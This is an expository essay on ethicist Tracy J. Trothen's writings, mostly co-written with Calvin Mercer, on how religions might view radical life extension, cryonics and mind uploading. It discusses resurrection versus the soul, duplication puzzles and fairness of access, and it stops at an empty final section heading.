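# Tracy J. Trothen on mind uploading, radical life extension and digital immortality

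## Trothen's work and the religious ideas it draws on

Tracy J. Trothen is a Canadian ethicist who writes about religion and technologies meant to make people stronger, smarter, better or longer-lived. She is an ordained minister of the United Church of Canada and a professor in the School of Religion and the School of Rehabilitation Therapy at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. Much of her writing concerns transhumanism, a movement to radically enhance human beings through technology, including by ending ageing. She wrote a good deal of this work with the American religion scholar Calvin Mercer. Some transhumanists hope to live for centuries, while others hope to leave the body and continue as software. Trothen compares these hopes with those found in religions' long-standing accounts of death and what follows it.

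Trothen came to the subject through hospital work and research on sport. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists a 1996 doctorate on how the United Church came to understand violence against women, and five years of spiritual care work at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Her first publications on enhancement, from 2008 onwards, dealt with genetically modified athletes. This background probably explains why, in her later work, she asks who has been left out of a discussion and is reluctant to treat the body as equipment.

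She edited two collections of essays with Mercer. *Religion and Transhumanism* (2014) opens with an introduction by Mercer and closes with a conclusion by Trothen, who also wrote its chapter on enhanced athletes. *Religion and Human Enhancement* (2017) is arranged the same way and includes a chapter by Trothen on biomedical attempts to make people more moral. She and Mercer also wrote a textbook, *Religion and the Technological Future* (2021). Its eleven chapters run from longer life through cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) to mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The textbook won a book prize from the International Society for Science and Religion.

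Her most recent book, *Understanding Religion and Artificial Intelligence* (Reed and Trothen, 2026), is mostly about other subjects. Reed and Trothen look at companion chatbots, aids for older adults, military drones and other AI systems, and ask whether people treat AI as "Special", a thing apart from ordinary tools. She and Mercer also have a book under contract, *"New" New Religious Movements*. In a summary of it, they call transhumanism "a kind of faith", though they doubt that it yet amounts to an organised religious movement.

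### Telling Trothen from Mercer

Mercer is the textbook's first author and has written a lot on the same topics, so readers can easily credit Trothen with arguments that are only his. Most of the textbook presents both authors' views, but a few passages give Trothen's own and are marked with a label such as "Professor Trothen explains".

A more serious mistake would be to attribute Mercer's solo work to Trothen. He has written alone on uploading at least three times: in *Mind Uploading and Christian Theology* (2016), in a chapter of the 2017 collection, and in *Mind Uploading, Embodied Existence, and Personal Identity* (2019). In a blog post on *Religion and Human Enhancement*, Mercer says he argues in the 2017 chapter that uploading need not compromise the importance that the Bible and theology give to physical existence. He makes a similar case for cryonics in *Resurrection of the Body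 and Cryonics* (2017), arguing that a patient revived by future doctors could count as a technological expression of Christian resurrection.

Trothen's CV lists no article or chapter of her own with uploading or cryonics in the title, although it lists one on radical life extension, under review in 2023. Readers have to piece together her view of uploading from the textbook she co-wrote and her solo writing about persons.

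### One life or many, a body or a soul

Mercer and Trothen (2020) define their terms in *Transhumanism, the Posthuman, and the Religions*, the third chapter of their textbook. A transhuman is still a human being, but with abilities well past the normal range, while a posthuman has changed so much that it is no longer human. They then extend the term "transhumanism" to sentient beings that develop apart from humans altogether, because they want to discuss intelligent robots under the same heading. This is convenient for a textbook, but it groups together cases that raise quite different questions for a religion. A 300-year-old woman with replacement organs and an upload of her mind both have some claim to be somebody who once lived an ordinary life, but a robot with no human ancestor does not.

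They classify the religions as monotheistic (Judaism, Christianity and Islam) or karmic (Hinduism, Buddhism, Daoism, Jainism and Sikhism). They prefer these labels to "Western" and "Eastern" because globalisation has spread the religions across the world, but they admit that the new labels are imperfect too.

Monotheists generally expect one life and one afterlife, while in the karmic religions a being passes through many lives, as a human, an animal, or an inhabitant of a heaven or hell, until it reaches liberation from the cycle. Under karma, Sanskrit for "deed", good actions in this life promote a next life closer to liberation. Mercer and Trothen compare karma to physical cause and effect, extended to morals. In an important Hindu tradition, an eternal soul moves from life to life, shedding bodies as people shed worn-out clothes, while Buddhists hold that rebirth happens without any soul-substance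 passing across. In both views a being dies many times, but for a monotheist death ends the only earthly life there is, so postponing it by 500 years is a different kind of act for a monotheist than for a Hindu or Buddhist.

The groups also disagree about what people need saving from. In monotheism, sin has estranged human beings from God, and salvation means reconciliation, by way of grace, confession, atonement or restitution. For contrast Mercer and Trothen take the pantheist strand of Hinduism, in which everything is God. The separate things that people think they see, including their own bodies, are an illusion, like a dream that the dreamer takes for real. There the trouble is ignorance, and salvation comes through knowledge, when the soul wakes up to its oneness with God. (Some Christians come closer to this than others: Eastern Orthodox and Mormon thinkers speak of theosis, in which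 God raises a person into the divine life.)

Ageing is not the root problem in either diagnosis, though transhumanists rank it high among the problems they want technology to fix. Living for a thousand years would not free a person from sin, on the monotheist account, or wake them from the dream, on the other.

The distinction that matters most for uploading is between resurrection and the immortality of the soul, and Christians are divided over it. Mercer and Trothen say that the Jewish and Christian scriptures, and mainstream Christian theology after them, describe a person as an inseparable unity of body and soul. On this view, a person can live after death only if God resurrects the whole person, with a transformed body. People who believe in the immortality of the soul think that the soul can exist apart from the body and that the soul is what God saves. Mercer and Trothen trace the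 Christian version of this belief to Greek and other dualist philosophies. They find it today among many conservative Protestants, who use the biblical word "resurrection" but have the immortality of the soul in mind.

Mercer's cryonics article adds detail to the doctrine, and the argument in it is his alone. The Greek word for resurrection, *anastasis*, comes from words for "up" and "stand", whereas the word for immortality, *athanasia*, means "not death". Rising can be mere resuscitation, as when Jesus brings Lazarus back to the life he had before. The apostle Paul promises believers more than this. According to Mercer, they will have bodies, those bodies will be radically changed, and they will still be the same people. Paul calls the result a "spiritual body", an idea that Mercer concedes is arguably incoherent.

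Resurrection and the immortal soul are more sharply opposed in the textbook than in church history. Many Christians have believed both that the soul survives death and that the body is raised later. Mercer himself mentions the intermediate state between death and the last day, part of which the Roman Catholic Church teaches as purgatory. A person in that state has no raised body yet, which seems much like a soul existing apart from the body.

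### Liberals and conservatives

Mercer and Trothen add a second scale, from liberal to conservative within each religion, because a person's religion alone is a poor guide to their views on technology. People at the liberal end believe that God works through the natural world, so science is knowledge of God's creation and technology can be a means of grace. Trothen makes this point in one of the passages marked as hers, using the theologian Philip Hefner's idea that humans are "created co-creators" whom God has charged with helping to create. People at the conservative end, in which Mercer and Trothen include fundamentalists, believe that the world is a place of temptation and that God saves people in spite of it. They see science as at best the work of sinners, with some breakthroughs owed to grace, and at worst the work of the devil.

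The authors expect conservatives to oppose transhumanism more than they expect liberals to support it. Because liberals also care about social justice, many of them are extremely cautious and some are opposed. They fear that the wealthy will get the enhancements and decide what the enhancements are for. Conservatives emphasise that human nature is fallen, and do not want to put so much control into human hands.

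The scale therefore predicts people's reasons better than it predicts whether they approve of a technology. A liberal might object to a life-extension programme because the poor will not get it, while a conservative might object to the same programme because sinful humans will misuse it. The scale is also hard to refute, since it is consistent with liberals being either for or against a technology. Mercer and Trothen offer it as a generalisation and give exceptions, such as Francis Collins, the evangelical Christian who led the Human Genome Project and sees no conflict between science and faith.

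They also predict that radical enhancement will produce "strange bedfellows", and their chapter contains a possible example. They expect conservative Protestants to distrust the technology, but these are also the Christians most likely to believe in a soul that can leave the body. That belief seems more compatible with moving a mind to a computer than the mainstream doctrine is.

### Trothen on what a person is

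Trothen set out her own account of the person in *Moral Bioenhancement through An Intersectional Theo-Ethical Lens* (2017), an article on moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs or brain stimulation that might improve people's morals. She concludes that such treatments are unwarranted for now and that education would do more good. She begins with the Christian doctrine that God made human beings in God's own image, and asks where in a person that image lies.

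One old answer is reason. Trothen observes that this answer suits transhumanists who see a person as fundamentally the brain and rational thought. Like other critics, she rejects it because it denies full personhood to children and people with cognitive impairments. She gives the example of people with dementia who have lost most of their short-term memory and much of their other memory, but often still respond when others say the rosary or sing hymns. She borrows the term "body memory" from the theologian John Swinton and argues that remembering and knowing involve more of a person than the brain's rational processes, so identity continues when cognition fails.

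The example counts against anyone who equates a person with a store of facts and recollections, but it does not settle whether a complete enough copy of a brain would leave the person out. A sceptic could reply that old hymns survive in parts of the brain that the disease has not yet reached, so they are still stored in the brain. Mercer cites the same idea from Swinton in his cryonics article, as a difficulty for people who have only their heads frozen, but then argues that a regrown or even robotic body might be enough. The idea is much more important to Trothen's argument.

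Another answer places the image of God in self-determination. Trothen thinks this affirms North American individualism and makes dependence look like a defect. She places the image of God in relationship instead. Christians believe that God is a Trinity, and therefore relational by nature. People who bear the image of such a God depend on one another, on God and on the rest of creation, and she counts their vulnerability as a virtue.

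Trothen is more interested in when an enhanced being would stop bearing God's image than in when it would stop being human. Humans appeared very late in a universe that she puts at 13.9 billion years old, and she infers that bearing the image does not depend on being human as such. It depends on accepting God's grace to reflect divine qualities, imperfectly, so a posthuman could bear it, at least in principle. In her view, people stop bearing the image when they stop valuing the interdependence of life and refuse to use their creative abilities for the good of relationships, and of the marginalised in particular.

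Trothen also says that the image of God gives every person a dignity that nobody has to earn, and it is odd if people can then forfeit it by valuing the wrong things. A newborn baby cannot value interdependence any more than it can reason, so as a test of who counts as a person, her criterion has the same problem she found in the old one. It works better for judging what a society does with its technologies, which is mostly how she uses it.

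Trothen writes that no single steady state defines who somebody is, and that change is a necessary part of being authentically human. She asks for some continuity with the person's own life story, and for attention to how the change affects everyone else. This view of identity leaves room for a person to change a great deal over a very long life. She does not discuss copies of a person.

### What reviewers made of the textbook

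Steve Lemke, of New Orleans Baptist Theological Seminary, admired the book and took its central thesis to be that the technological future is "veritably inevitable". He added that Mercer and Trothen prescribe no particular path and call on religious thinkers to get involved before anyone makes irreversible decisions. His reading of the thesis fits the third chapter, where they write that some degree of radical enhancement is "almost assuredly" coming and that posthuman beings may be coming too.

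Together, those two positions leave little room for the answer "no", because authors who hold both treat the outcome as more or less settled and stay neutral about how to reach it. Trothen does leave room for that answer when she writes alone, since she says "not for now" about moral bioenhancement.

Reviewers differed on the tone of *Religion and the Technological Future*. The publisher's page describes the book as having no bias for or against enhancement, and quotes a review by Beth Singler that credits it with "a healthy scepticism". Melanie Dzugan, reviewing it for *Reading Religion* (2024), found it optimistic about technology, and thought this a useful corrective for students who assume that enhancement is either hype or evil. Mercer and Trothen disclose in a footnote that Mercer sits on the academic advisory council of the Christian Transhumanist Association and that Trothen is a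 member.

Dzugan's more serious complaint is that the book may leave undergraduates with the idea that religions are mainly sets of beliefs, and perhaps outdated ones, given repeated phrases like "if religions survive". For example, she says the book quotes the transhumanist James Hughes, a Buddhist, without explaining how his Buddhism shapes his transhumanism, and lists what the Mormon Transhumanist Association believes without saying how the Mormon church regards it.

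The third chapter gives her complaint considerable support. It introduces each religion through its doctrines of God, the human being and salvation, and when it mentions a ritual, such as the Eucharist, it does so to illustrate a doctrine. The complaint applies less to Trothen's own article, which describes people with dementia responding to hymns and the rosary whether or not they can still state a belief.

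Lemke and Dzugan both note that the book deals mostly with Christianity. The authors say this is because Christian and Jewish scholars have done most of the work on enhancement so far, and they call their remarks on the religions "very preliminary". When they discuss Hindu or Buddhist responses, they are therefore often estimating where a doctrine might lead, with fewer Hindu or Buddhist writers on enhancement to check their estimates against.

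## Radical life extension: death, rebirth and fairness

People who hope for radical life extension usually want doctors to repair the damage of ageing as it builds up, so that people in their nineties are as healthy as people in their twenties. An advocate's page, *the abolition of aging*, lists kinds of damage that treatment would clear away before they led to disease, including plaques, chronic inflammation, mutated DNA and weakened immunity. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *super longevity* page adds some hoped-for treatments, such as stem cells, drugs that remove worn-out cells, and printed or regrown organs.

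The treatments could arrive one after another. The historian Michael Bess, in *Strategies for Radically Increasing the Human Healthspan*, quotes the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey on his idea of "longevity escape velocity". A treatment might give a woman of 70 another 20 healthy years, and within those years researchers might find a better one that gives her 30 more. If researchers keep finding the next treatment before the last one wears off, she never dies of ageing, and her life has no fixed limit. Moeller and Andres Porras (2025), in *Human enhancement, past and present*, accept that the project may never succeed, but think it is worth debating now because scientists must already decide whether to work on it.

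Even complete success would not make her immortal, since she could still die in a car crash, a war or an epidemic. Suppose she stops ageing and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of death every year, which is about the risk for a young American adult today. On average she would live another 1,000 years. She would have a 37% chance of living that long, and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Unless the yearly risk keeps falling towards zero, she will certainly die eventually.

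Enthusiasts sometimes used to "bandy around" the word "immortality", as Mercer and Trothen recall on page 72 of the textbook, in a passage Dzugan quotes in Reading Religion. Transhumanists then found that some religious people objected to gaining immortality through technology and not through God. Most advocates now speak in more measured terms because they needed public support for their research. Some of the earlier claims were openly competitive with religion. According to Krüger (2010), in *The Suspension of Death*, advocates of cryonics thought it would overcome religion by offering a technological route to immortality.

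Mercer and Trothen describe the change as tactical and do not say that anyone gave up the old hope. Gwern, in *‘longevity’ directory*, lists a 2026 headline about a plan to "live forever" and another about "Vitalists" who believe that death is "wrong", though journalists often choose the wording of headlines. The newer terms are not neutral either. In *Radical Human Enhancement and Ethics*, the textbook's fourth chapter, Mercer and Trothen (2020) point out that "prolongevity" sounds more favourable than "extreme longevity", and that "radical life extension" can sound good or bad depending on how one feels about radical things.

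Dropping the word "immortality" avoids confusing radical life extension with the eternal life that Christians hope for, which is a transformed life with God. Stem-cell treatments could not provide that. Religious people can more easily judge the project as medicine once its supporters stop describing it as an alternative to heaven.

### Healing and the value of suffering

Radical life extension has a good deal in its favour if it is judged as medicine. Trothen summarises the religious reasons in a passage marked as her own in Mercer and Trothen's third chapter. Christians have the stories of Jesus healing the sick. Buddhists try to reduce suffering by loosening their attachment to the self. Daoists have practices for health and long life, and for Jews the preservation of life is the highest *mitzvah*, or commandment. Hindus, she says, think that people must undergo deserved suffering to ward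 off bad karma but can reduce undeserved suffering.

These reasons support medicine in general, and they support a very long life to different degrees. Daoist practices aim at long life directly. Jesus' healings gave sick people an ordinary life back, and the Gospels do not describe him giving anyone a few extra centuries. The Buddhist aim may even count against the project, because somebody who wants another 900 years as herself seems rather attached to that self. (She could answer that she wants the time for practice.)

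Trothen adds, as a limit, that religious people value some "unavoidable creaturely suffering" because it can contribute to spiritual growth and community. But if the therapies worked, the frailty of old age would become avoidable, and her limit would no longer give anyone a reason to put up with it.

People might still lose something, such as the closeness that can grow between a frail parent and the children who care for her. For *Religious Perspectives on Human Suffering* (2015), experts from six faith traditions considered whether suffering has value and whether anything is lost when medicine prevents it. All of them still held that medicine should relieve suffering.

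It is also hard to object to life extension on the grounds that it goes beyond healing. Mercer and Trothen point to the pacemaker, which is a therapy because it regulates a patient's heart, and arguably an enhancement because it prolongs life. Hardly anyone now questions the ethics of pacemakers. Mercer and Trothen conclude that religious people should draw the line where a technology violates their beliefs, rather than at what is medically "normal".

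### One life of 1,000 years

The example of a woman who lives for 1,000 years, about as long as twelve successive lives of 80 years, can show which beliefs a very long life would affect.

If her religion teaches that one life is followed by one afterlife, she still has both, but the afterlife starts 920 years later. The doctrine does not depend on how long the life lasts, and in Genesis, Methuselah lives 969 years. She has about twelve times as long to sin and to repent. An Eastern Orthodox Christian, who hopes to pass through purification and illumination to union with God within a single lifetime, might welcome the extra time, but a widow who expects to meet her husband again in heaven might not.

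For a Hindu or a Buddhist, a 1,000-year life would replace about twelve deaths and rebirths with one. Since a person's deeds shape her next birth, much of their effect would come later. Mercer and Trothen write that in Hinduism a soul can pass through thousands of rebirths before liberation. A soul that needed 1,000 lives would take 80,000 years if each life lasted 80 years, and a million years if each lasted 1,000. Somebody born into misery would also wait much longer for a better birth.

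But the number of lives may not matter. If liberation depends on how much a person has understood, or how much good she has done, she could perhaps make twelve lifetimes' progress in one long life, without starting again as an infant each time. Buddhists also hold that a person can become enlightened in this lifetime, although it may take many. A long and healthy life therefore looks more like an opportunity to progress towards liberation than a delay.

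Mercer and Trothen leave students to discuss how karma and reincarnation might "be revised or reinterpreted to be relevant" if people begin to live for thousands of years. They seem to assume that the doctrines would need revising, which is far from obvious. Traditional Buddhist cosmology already has gods who live much longer than 1,000 years, then die and are reborn like everyone else. Actual immortality would be much harder to reconcile with the doctrines, since a person who never died would never be reborn and would stay in the world indefinitely without having been liberated from it.

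### Whether more time brings anyone closer to God

Some Christians object to wanting radical life extension at all. Moeller and Andres Porras write that no major branch of Christianity insists on a particular view of life extension and that Christian thinkers are often ambivalent, but they report that the bioethicist Gilbert Meilaender is more critical. He holds that Christians' deepest desire is to enjoy God directly for all eternity, and that even an indefinitely long life on earth could never satisfy it.

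Moeller and Andres Porras answer him by citing medieval writers who wanted longer lives for religious reasons. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century Franciscan friar and philosopher, largely blamed human stupidity for why lives had become shorter since Adam. In his view, people lived and ate badly and passed their weakened bodies on to their children, so almost everyone died before the time God had appointed. Bacon thought medicine and alchemy could restore some of those years. A better body would be closer to the one God would give at the resurrection, and it would help the soul grow in wisdom and virtue. Giles of Lessines, a Dominican of the same century, supposed that God had given the first generations such long lives so that they could gather the knowledge of nature, especially astrology, that people need to rise to the knowledge of God.

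These writers saw a longer life as preparation for God rather than a way of putting God off. Moeller and Andres Porras suggest that today's Christian critics of life extension, rather than its supporters, may therefore be out of step with their tradition.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a Christian who wants a longer life must want God less. It is weaker against Meilaender's point as they report it, because Bacon would have agreed with him. Bacon believed that true immortality could come only from God, at the end of history. Most medieval authors wanted people to reach the maximum age that God and nature allowed, whereas de Grey wants no maximum. Preparation is supposed to end, and a person who takes every new treatment to go on preparing may simply not want to die. The tradition is also mixed, since some medieval Christians thought God had shortened human life so that people would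 not fester in their sin for too long.

The same medieval writers would have objected to sacrificing everything else for a long life. The church of their time ranked charity above every other good, and Christians founded hospitals, leper houses and orphanages. Moeller and Andres Porras think this ranking gives reason to question the time and money people now put into life-extension research. Trothen judges an enhancement by whether it serves relationships and the marginalised, which leads to much the same challenge.

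### Who gets the extra years

Transhumanists often defend life extension as a matter of free choice. As Mercer and Trothen paraphrase the argument, people who do not want the technology need not use it, but they should not stop others from seeking "health and happiness for 500 years". They reply that a person who cannot afford a treatment has little choice about it. Their example is Luxturna, a gene therapy for one kind of congenital blindness, which costs about $850,000. Many people cannot get it, even though it cures a disability and is not an enhancement.

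Luxturna may be a poor guide to the price of a treatment for ageing, because it treats a rare condition and its makers have few patients from whom to recover their costs. Everyone ages, so a treatment for ageing would have an enormous market and might become cheap. Mercer and Trothen say only that the rich will have better access "at least initially". But an initial advantage matters much more here than it does with telephones, because a 70-year-old who waits 30 years for a cheaper treatment will probably die before getting it.

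Mercer and Trothen also ask who makes the decisions, using an example from sport. Swimmers in full-length polyurethane suits broke 43 records at an international competition in 2009, after which the sport's governing body banned the suits. Not every athlete had a say in whether the suits should be an option. Mercer and Trothen propose "co-design", which means involving marginalised people in developing a technology from the beginning. At present, they write, most leading transhumanists are white, privileged men from Europe and North America. Lemke also reports the book's concern that poorer people may be unable to pay and tend to have no part in the deliberations.

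Mercer and Trothen expect new technology to make existing injustice worse if nobody corrects it. In a sentence that Dzugan quotes in Reading Religion, they warn that in an unjust world technologies risk "not only perpetuating but amplifying" the values behind the injustice. Their ethics chapter gives the example of a utilitarian who, judging case by case, might give expensive life-extending treatment to someone making dramatic contributions to science or politics, because so many others would benefit. Repeated often enough, that reasoning would keep already powerful people in power for centuries. Moeller and Andres Porras similarly worry that political and cultural divides could harden without new generations of leaders, scholars and activists to challenge them.

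Mercer and Trothen answer the utilitarian with religious principles that uphold the incomparable value of each life, and with the "preferential option for the poor", which in Christian liberation theology means that people on the social margins come first. They add an argument from the theological left that scarce money should not go to enhancement research while so many people are hungry or homeless. But they also quote the bioethicist John Harris, who says that "therapy delayed is therapy denied". Harris is arguing against excessive caution about safety, but his point applies to fairness too. Withholding a working treatment until everyone could have it would let people die without saving anyone. The objection from justice is therefore a better argument for public funding and for giving more people a say in research than for a ban.

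People who expect to die before any such treatment exists can try cryonics, which Lemke reports the textbook presents as a way to last until future doctors find a cure. Mercer, writing alone in *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics*, calls it a stop-gap and considers three ways Christians might interpret a successful revival: as waking from a long coma, as a resuscitation like that of Lazarus, or as a resurrection. He thinks resurrection is the most likely interpretation, because revival would come so far in the future that doctors could return the patient in a transformed body. One objection is that resurrection leads to eternal life, whereas a revived body would still decay. Mercer replies that new technology could keep reversing the decay, and the patient could return to storage whenever necessary. That would again only postpone death, with the same odds of a fatal accident between treatments.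 No one can yet revive a patient, and EBSCO's *Cryonics* entry explains that existing methods damage tissue in ways that current science cannot reverse. Cryonics Society's *TODAY* (2026) reports on better storage, at about −140°C instead of −196°C, to reduce the risk of cracks through the organs. SevenPonds' *Alternatives To Burial* cites a BBC headline from January 2025 that puts the price at $200,000, which customers pay without knowing whether there will ever be a cure.

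## Mind uploading: resurrection, the soul and the digital copy

Cryonics customers pay to keep their brains until somebody can repair them. People who hope for mind uploading would give up the brain itself but keep the information in it, such as memory and personality, as Mercer (2020) explains in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*. The textbook's ninth chapter is titled "Mind Uploading: Cyber Beings and Digital Immortality", and Lemke reports that the uploaded person might have an artificial body or no body at all.

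Nobody can yet upload a human being. In 2023 the closest thing was a "first draft" of a digital map of the connections in a mouse's neocortex, according to Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*. Two imagined procedures come up most often, and *‘Through Valley of the Shadow of Death’* (2025) summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's account of them. One is a destructive scan: technicians freeze the brain, study it layer by layer and build a computer model that behaves as its neurons did. The other is gradual replacement: tiny devices take over from the neurons one at a time, each imitating the cell it replaces, until the processing can move to a computer. (Chalmers also considers a scanner that would record a living brain from outside and leave it unharmed, which would be the hardest to build.)

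Anyone who hopes to survive either procedure has to think of a person as something like a pattern that a different material could carry. In *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, Lorrimar (2019) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

### One scan and two copies

Suppose technicians scan the brain of a woman called Ruth, which kills her, and then start two copies on two computers. Both copies remember her wedding and sincerely say they are Ruth. After a day, one has been talking to her daughter and the other has been reading, so their memories differ, and the technicians could switch one off while the other kept running. So they are two people, if they are people at all. Ruth was one person, so she cannot be both of them, and neither copy has a better claim to be her than the other.

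Lemke lists this "duplication objection" among the problems that Mercer and Trothen recognise, and he considers it serious. A duplicate can match the original in every respect and still be a second thing. Lemke credits the objection to John Locke, which seems to be a mistake. Locke argued in the 1690s that a person goes wherever her consciousness goes, which is closer to the view that the objection is meant to refute. Samuel Clarke used an early version of the objection against one of Locke's defenders, and Bernard Williams made it famous in the 1950s with a story about two brothers who both seem to remember being Guy Fawkes.

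The problem remains even if the technicians start only one copy. If Ruth survives as a single copy but not as one of a pair, her survival depends on whether somebody in another room presses a second button, which is hard to believe. One response is to conclude that the single copy isn't Ruth either. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that identity is not what matters, and that having two such successors would be about as good for Ruth as ordinary survival. A secular transhumanist can accept this fairly easily, but it is harder for somebody who expects God to judge each person, because one copy might repent while the other commits a murder, and both would share Ruth's past.

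Gradual replacement looks better for Ruth. She stays awake throughout, and there is never a second Ruth. It raises the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, which Lemke also mentions. If shipwrights replace a ship plank by plank, when does it become a different ship? Lemke thinks ordinary bodies go through the same thing because they replace every cell every seven years, but most neurons in the brain last a lifetime. Faruque (2026), in *Immortality through AI?*, reports a more careful version from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who points out that even long-lived neurons keep exchanging their molecules, so what lasts is the organisation.

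Kurzweil accepts that a copy made while the original is still alive, which he calls "You 2", would be somebody else, but he thinks a person would survive gradual replacement. Both procedures could end with the same digital brain, so he has to rely entirely on the continuity between the steps of the replacement. That continuity would protect Ruth only until she is software, when anybody with access can copy her. Kurzweil recommends frequent backups, but restoring Ruth from last month's backup after an accident would mean starting a copy, much as the technicians did on Tuesday.

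### The Christian case for the body

Even if Ruth could survive as a copy, many theologians would object that a human being is a body as well as a mind. Mercer and Trothen give the Christian reasons for this view in their third chapter, where they explain the doctrine of resurrection, so applying those reasons to uploading is partly an inference.

In Genesis, God makes the whole physical world and calls it "very good" before anyone has sinned, so having a body is not a punishment or a trap. Christians also believe that God became flesh in Jesus, a doctrine called the Incarnation. Some early Christians, the docetists (from the Greek for "to seem"), taught that Jesus only seemed to be human. The church rejected their view, and in 451 the Council of Chalcedon declared Jesus fully divine and fully human, body included. In the Eucharist, Christians eat bread that they understand, literally or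 symbolically, as the body of Christ. They hope that God will raise the whole person, in "a new heaven and a new earth".

Some of these reasons count against uploading more than others. Silicon is part of the physical world too, so the goodness of creation does not obviously rule out a person who runs on it. The Eucharist is a practical difficulty because a mind in a computer cannot eat bread. The Incarnation counts heavily against uploading only if people who want to be uploaded think of the body roughly as the docetists did.

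If a silicon copy of a person is still that person, then the material made little difference to who they were, and their body was a husk. Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, call this a docetic belief. They also see a likeness to the ancient gnostics, who believed in a divine spark trapped in matter. For the uploader, information is the spark and the digital world is where it finally belongs. The comparison is awkward for transhumanists such as Max More, who say they reject the supernatural.

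Burdett and Leung do not object to describing a person in terms of information. Thomas Aquinas taught that the soul is the form of the body, meaning that it makes this particular matter a human being. Burdett and Leung think information can play a similar role, as part of the physical world rather than something separable from it.

Their criticism fits Moravec's "mere jelly" very well. It fits some other uploaders less well. Lorrimar notes that Kurzweil thinks an uploaded mind "will need a body", because so much human thinking is about physical needs and desires, and that Nick Bostrom has suggested simulated bodies with ordinary sensations. An upload also needs hardware, so it never leaves matter altogether. (A simulated body may actually be the most docetic option of all, since it would only seem to walk and eat.)

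### A soul that can leave the body

Mercer and Trothen say that many conservative Protestants think God saves only the soul. Christians who believe this are open to much the same criticism as the uploaders, because in both views the real person leaves the body behind and lives on elsewhere. The notes to *Theology & the Trickiest Questions in Transhumanism*, the Christian Transhumanist Association's interview with Mercer, mention the accusation that transhumanists denigrate the body, followed by the question "what if the critique goes the other way?"

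The resemblance is also a problem for transhumanists. The New Atlantis reports that Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher and transhumanist, thinks uploading will not preserve personal identity. He thinks people who hope it will are treating the mind as a separate thing from the body, which is inconsistent with their materialism.

Belief in a separable soul gives conservative Protestants a reason to reject uploading, although it might seem to make uploading easier to accept. On the usual view, nobody can copy a soul, and it goes to God at death. If Ruth had a soul, it left when the scan killed her, and the copies that started on Tuesday are machines with her memories. A Christian who believes in resurrection has to decide what counts as a body before rejecting uploading.

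Laakasuo and colleagues have some evidence on how people with such beliefs react. They recruited 1,040 people online and kept 1,007 after exclusions. Participants read a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants then judged his actions on nine items, which the researchers averaged into a score from 1 to 7, where a higher score meant more moral approval.

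The 298 people who thought that the conscious personality ends at death gave an average approval rating of 4.58. The 369 who were unsure gave 4.21, and the 340 who believed that it survives in some form gave 3.91. Believers approved least, but their average was so close to the midpoint of 4 that it would be misleading to say they condemned him. People who felt that their own lives mattered in the universe also approved somewhat less, whatever they believed about the afterlife. The correlation was −0.19, so this feeling accounts for less than 4% of the variation in approval.

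The survey cannot show that believing in an afterlife makes people disapprove of mind uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues collected the data as part of another study, measured everything at one time, and call their analysis exploratory. They also grouped belief in an immortal soul with belief in reincarnation, so the averages do not separate conservative Protestants from Hindus. Only about a quarter of the participants were monotheists. Some participants may have been judging a suicide, since the scientist's body dies, but an earlier study with the same story controlled for attitudes to suicide, and its other findings held. In that earlier work, people who were more religious approved less in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. The researchers deliberately avoided a story with two copies, so nobody in the survey judged a case like Ruth's.

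### A new body or a new birth

In *Resurrection of the Body and Cryonics*, Mercer allows that life in a robotic body could qualify as resurrection, because Paul's "spiritual body" also differs in composition from the old one (the risen Jesus, for example, moves through doors). Mercer was writing about frozen patients, so applying his argument to an uploaded copy in a robot is an inference. He also warns in the article that uploading raises doubts about identity that an ordinary revival would not.

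Giving the copy a robot body is a transformation, but a resurrected person must also be the same person as before. The robot body doesn't establish that the copy is Ruth, since the technicians could build two. In the Gospel stories that Mercer cites, the risen Jesus shows the disciples his hands and feet and invites Thomas to touch his wounds. Paul compares the old body to a seed and the new one to the plant that grows from it. In both cases the new body is physically connected to the old one, whereas Ruth's robot would have no marks from her old body and did not grow from it.

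Resurrection, like uploading, has a duplication problem, because a God who can raise one Ruth from scattered dust could presumably raise two. Christians can answer that God would not do it, but nobody can be as sure that a company that owns her digital file would not duplicate her.

Resurrection also comes after death and does not prevent it. *Through Valley of the Shadow of Death* applies this idea to uploading, drawing on the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw death as an agent of transformation. On this view, a person who uploads herself passes through death into another kind of life, and transhumanists are wrong to treat death as something to defeat. This is a fair description of a destructive scan, but it is less clear at what point death would occur if devices replaced Ruth's neurons one at a time.

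Lorrimar draws on research into how people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience. People call affection warm because touching somebody is warm, and say that prices rise because the water level rises when they fill a glass. She concludes that a computer could not have a truly human mind, because "human minds come in human bodies". But she does not think theology forbids uploading, and she points out that the imperishable body Paul describes is also a radical departure from present life. She is more concerned about worship, because believers learn their faith partly through stories and the movements of a liturgy, and an upload might no longer understand either.

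Uploading does not seem to fit the Hindu idea of rebirth, although a soul moving into a new body may sound more like rebirth than resurrection. In the Hindu tradition that Mercer and Trothen describe, the soul is the infinite centre of a life and is distinct from the body. Ruth's memories of her wedding are not that soul, so copying them would not move it. Her deeds are also supposed to shape her next birth, but here the technicians choose it. By this account, Donald Braxton seems wrong to predict, as quoted in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 11*, that uploading will turn "the transmigration of the soul" from a matter of faith into a scientific fact.

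Buddhist rebirth is a closer match, because no soul-substance passes from one life to the next. Buddhists traditionally compare rebirth to one lamp lighting another. One lamp can light two others, so Ruth's copies are less of a paradox for a Buddhist, who doesn't believe in a single unchanging self that must be in one of them. *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2* (Brenner, 2024) includes among the possible accounts of an uploaded person the view that there is no self, as well as the views that she would be a soul, a computer or a pattern. Buddhists would still have to say which copy inherits Ruth's karma. Because they teach that everything is impermanent, they could accept a copy as her successor without believing it would last forever. These are inferences from doctrines, and Hindu and Buddhist thinkers might well draw different ones.

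### Whether an upload could belong to a church

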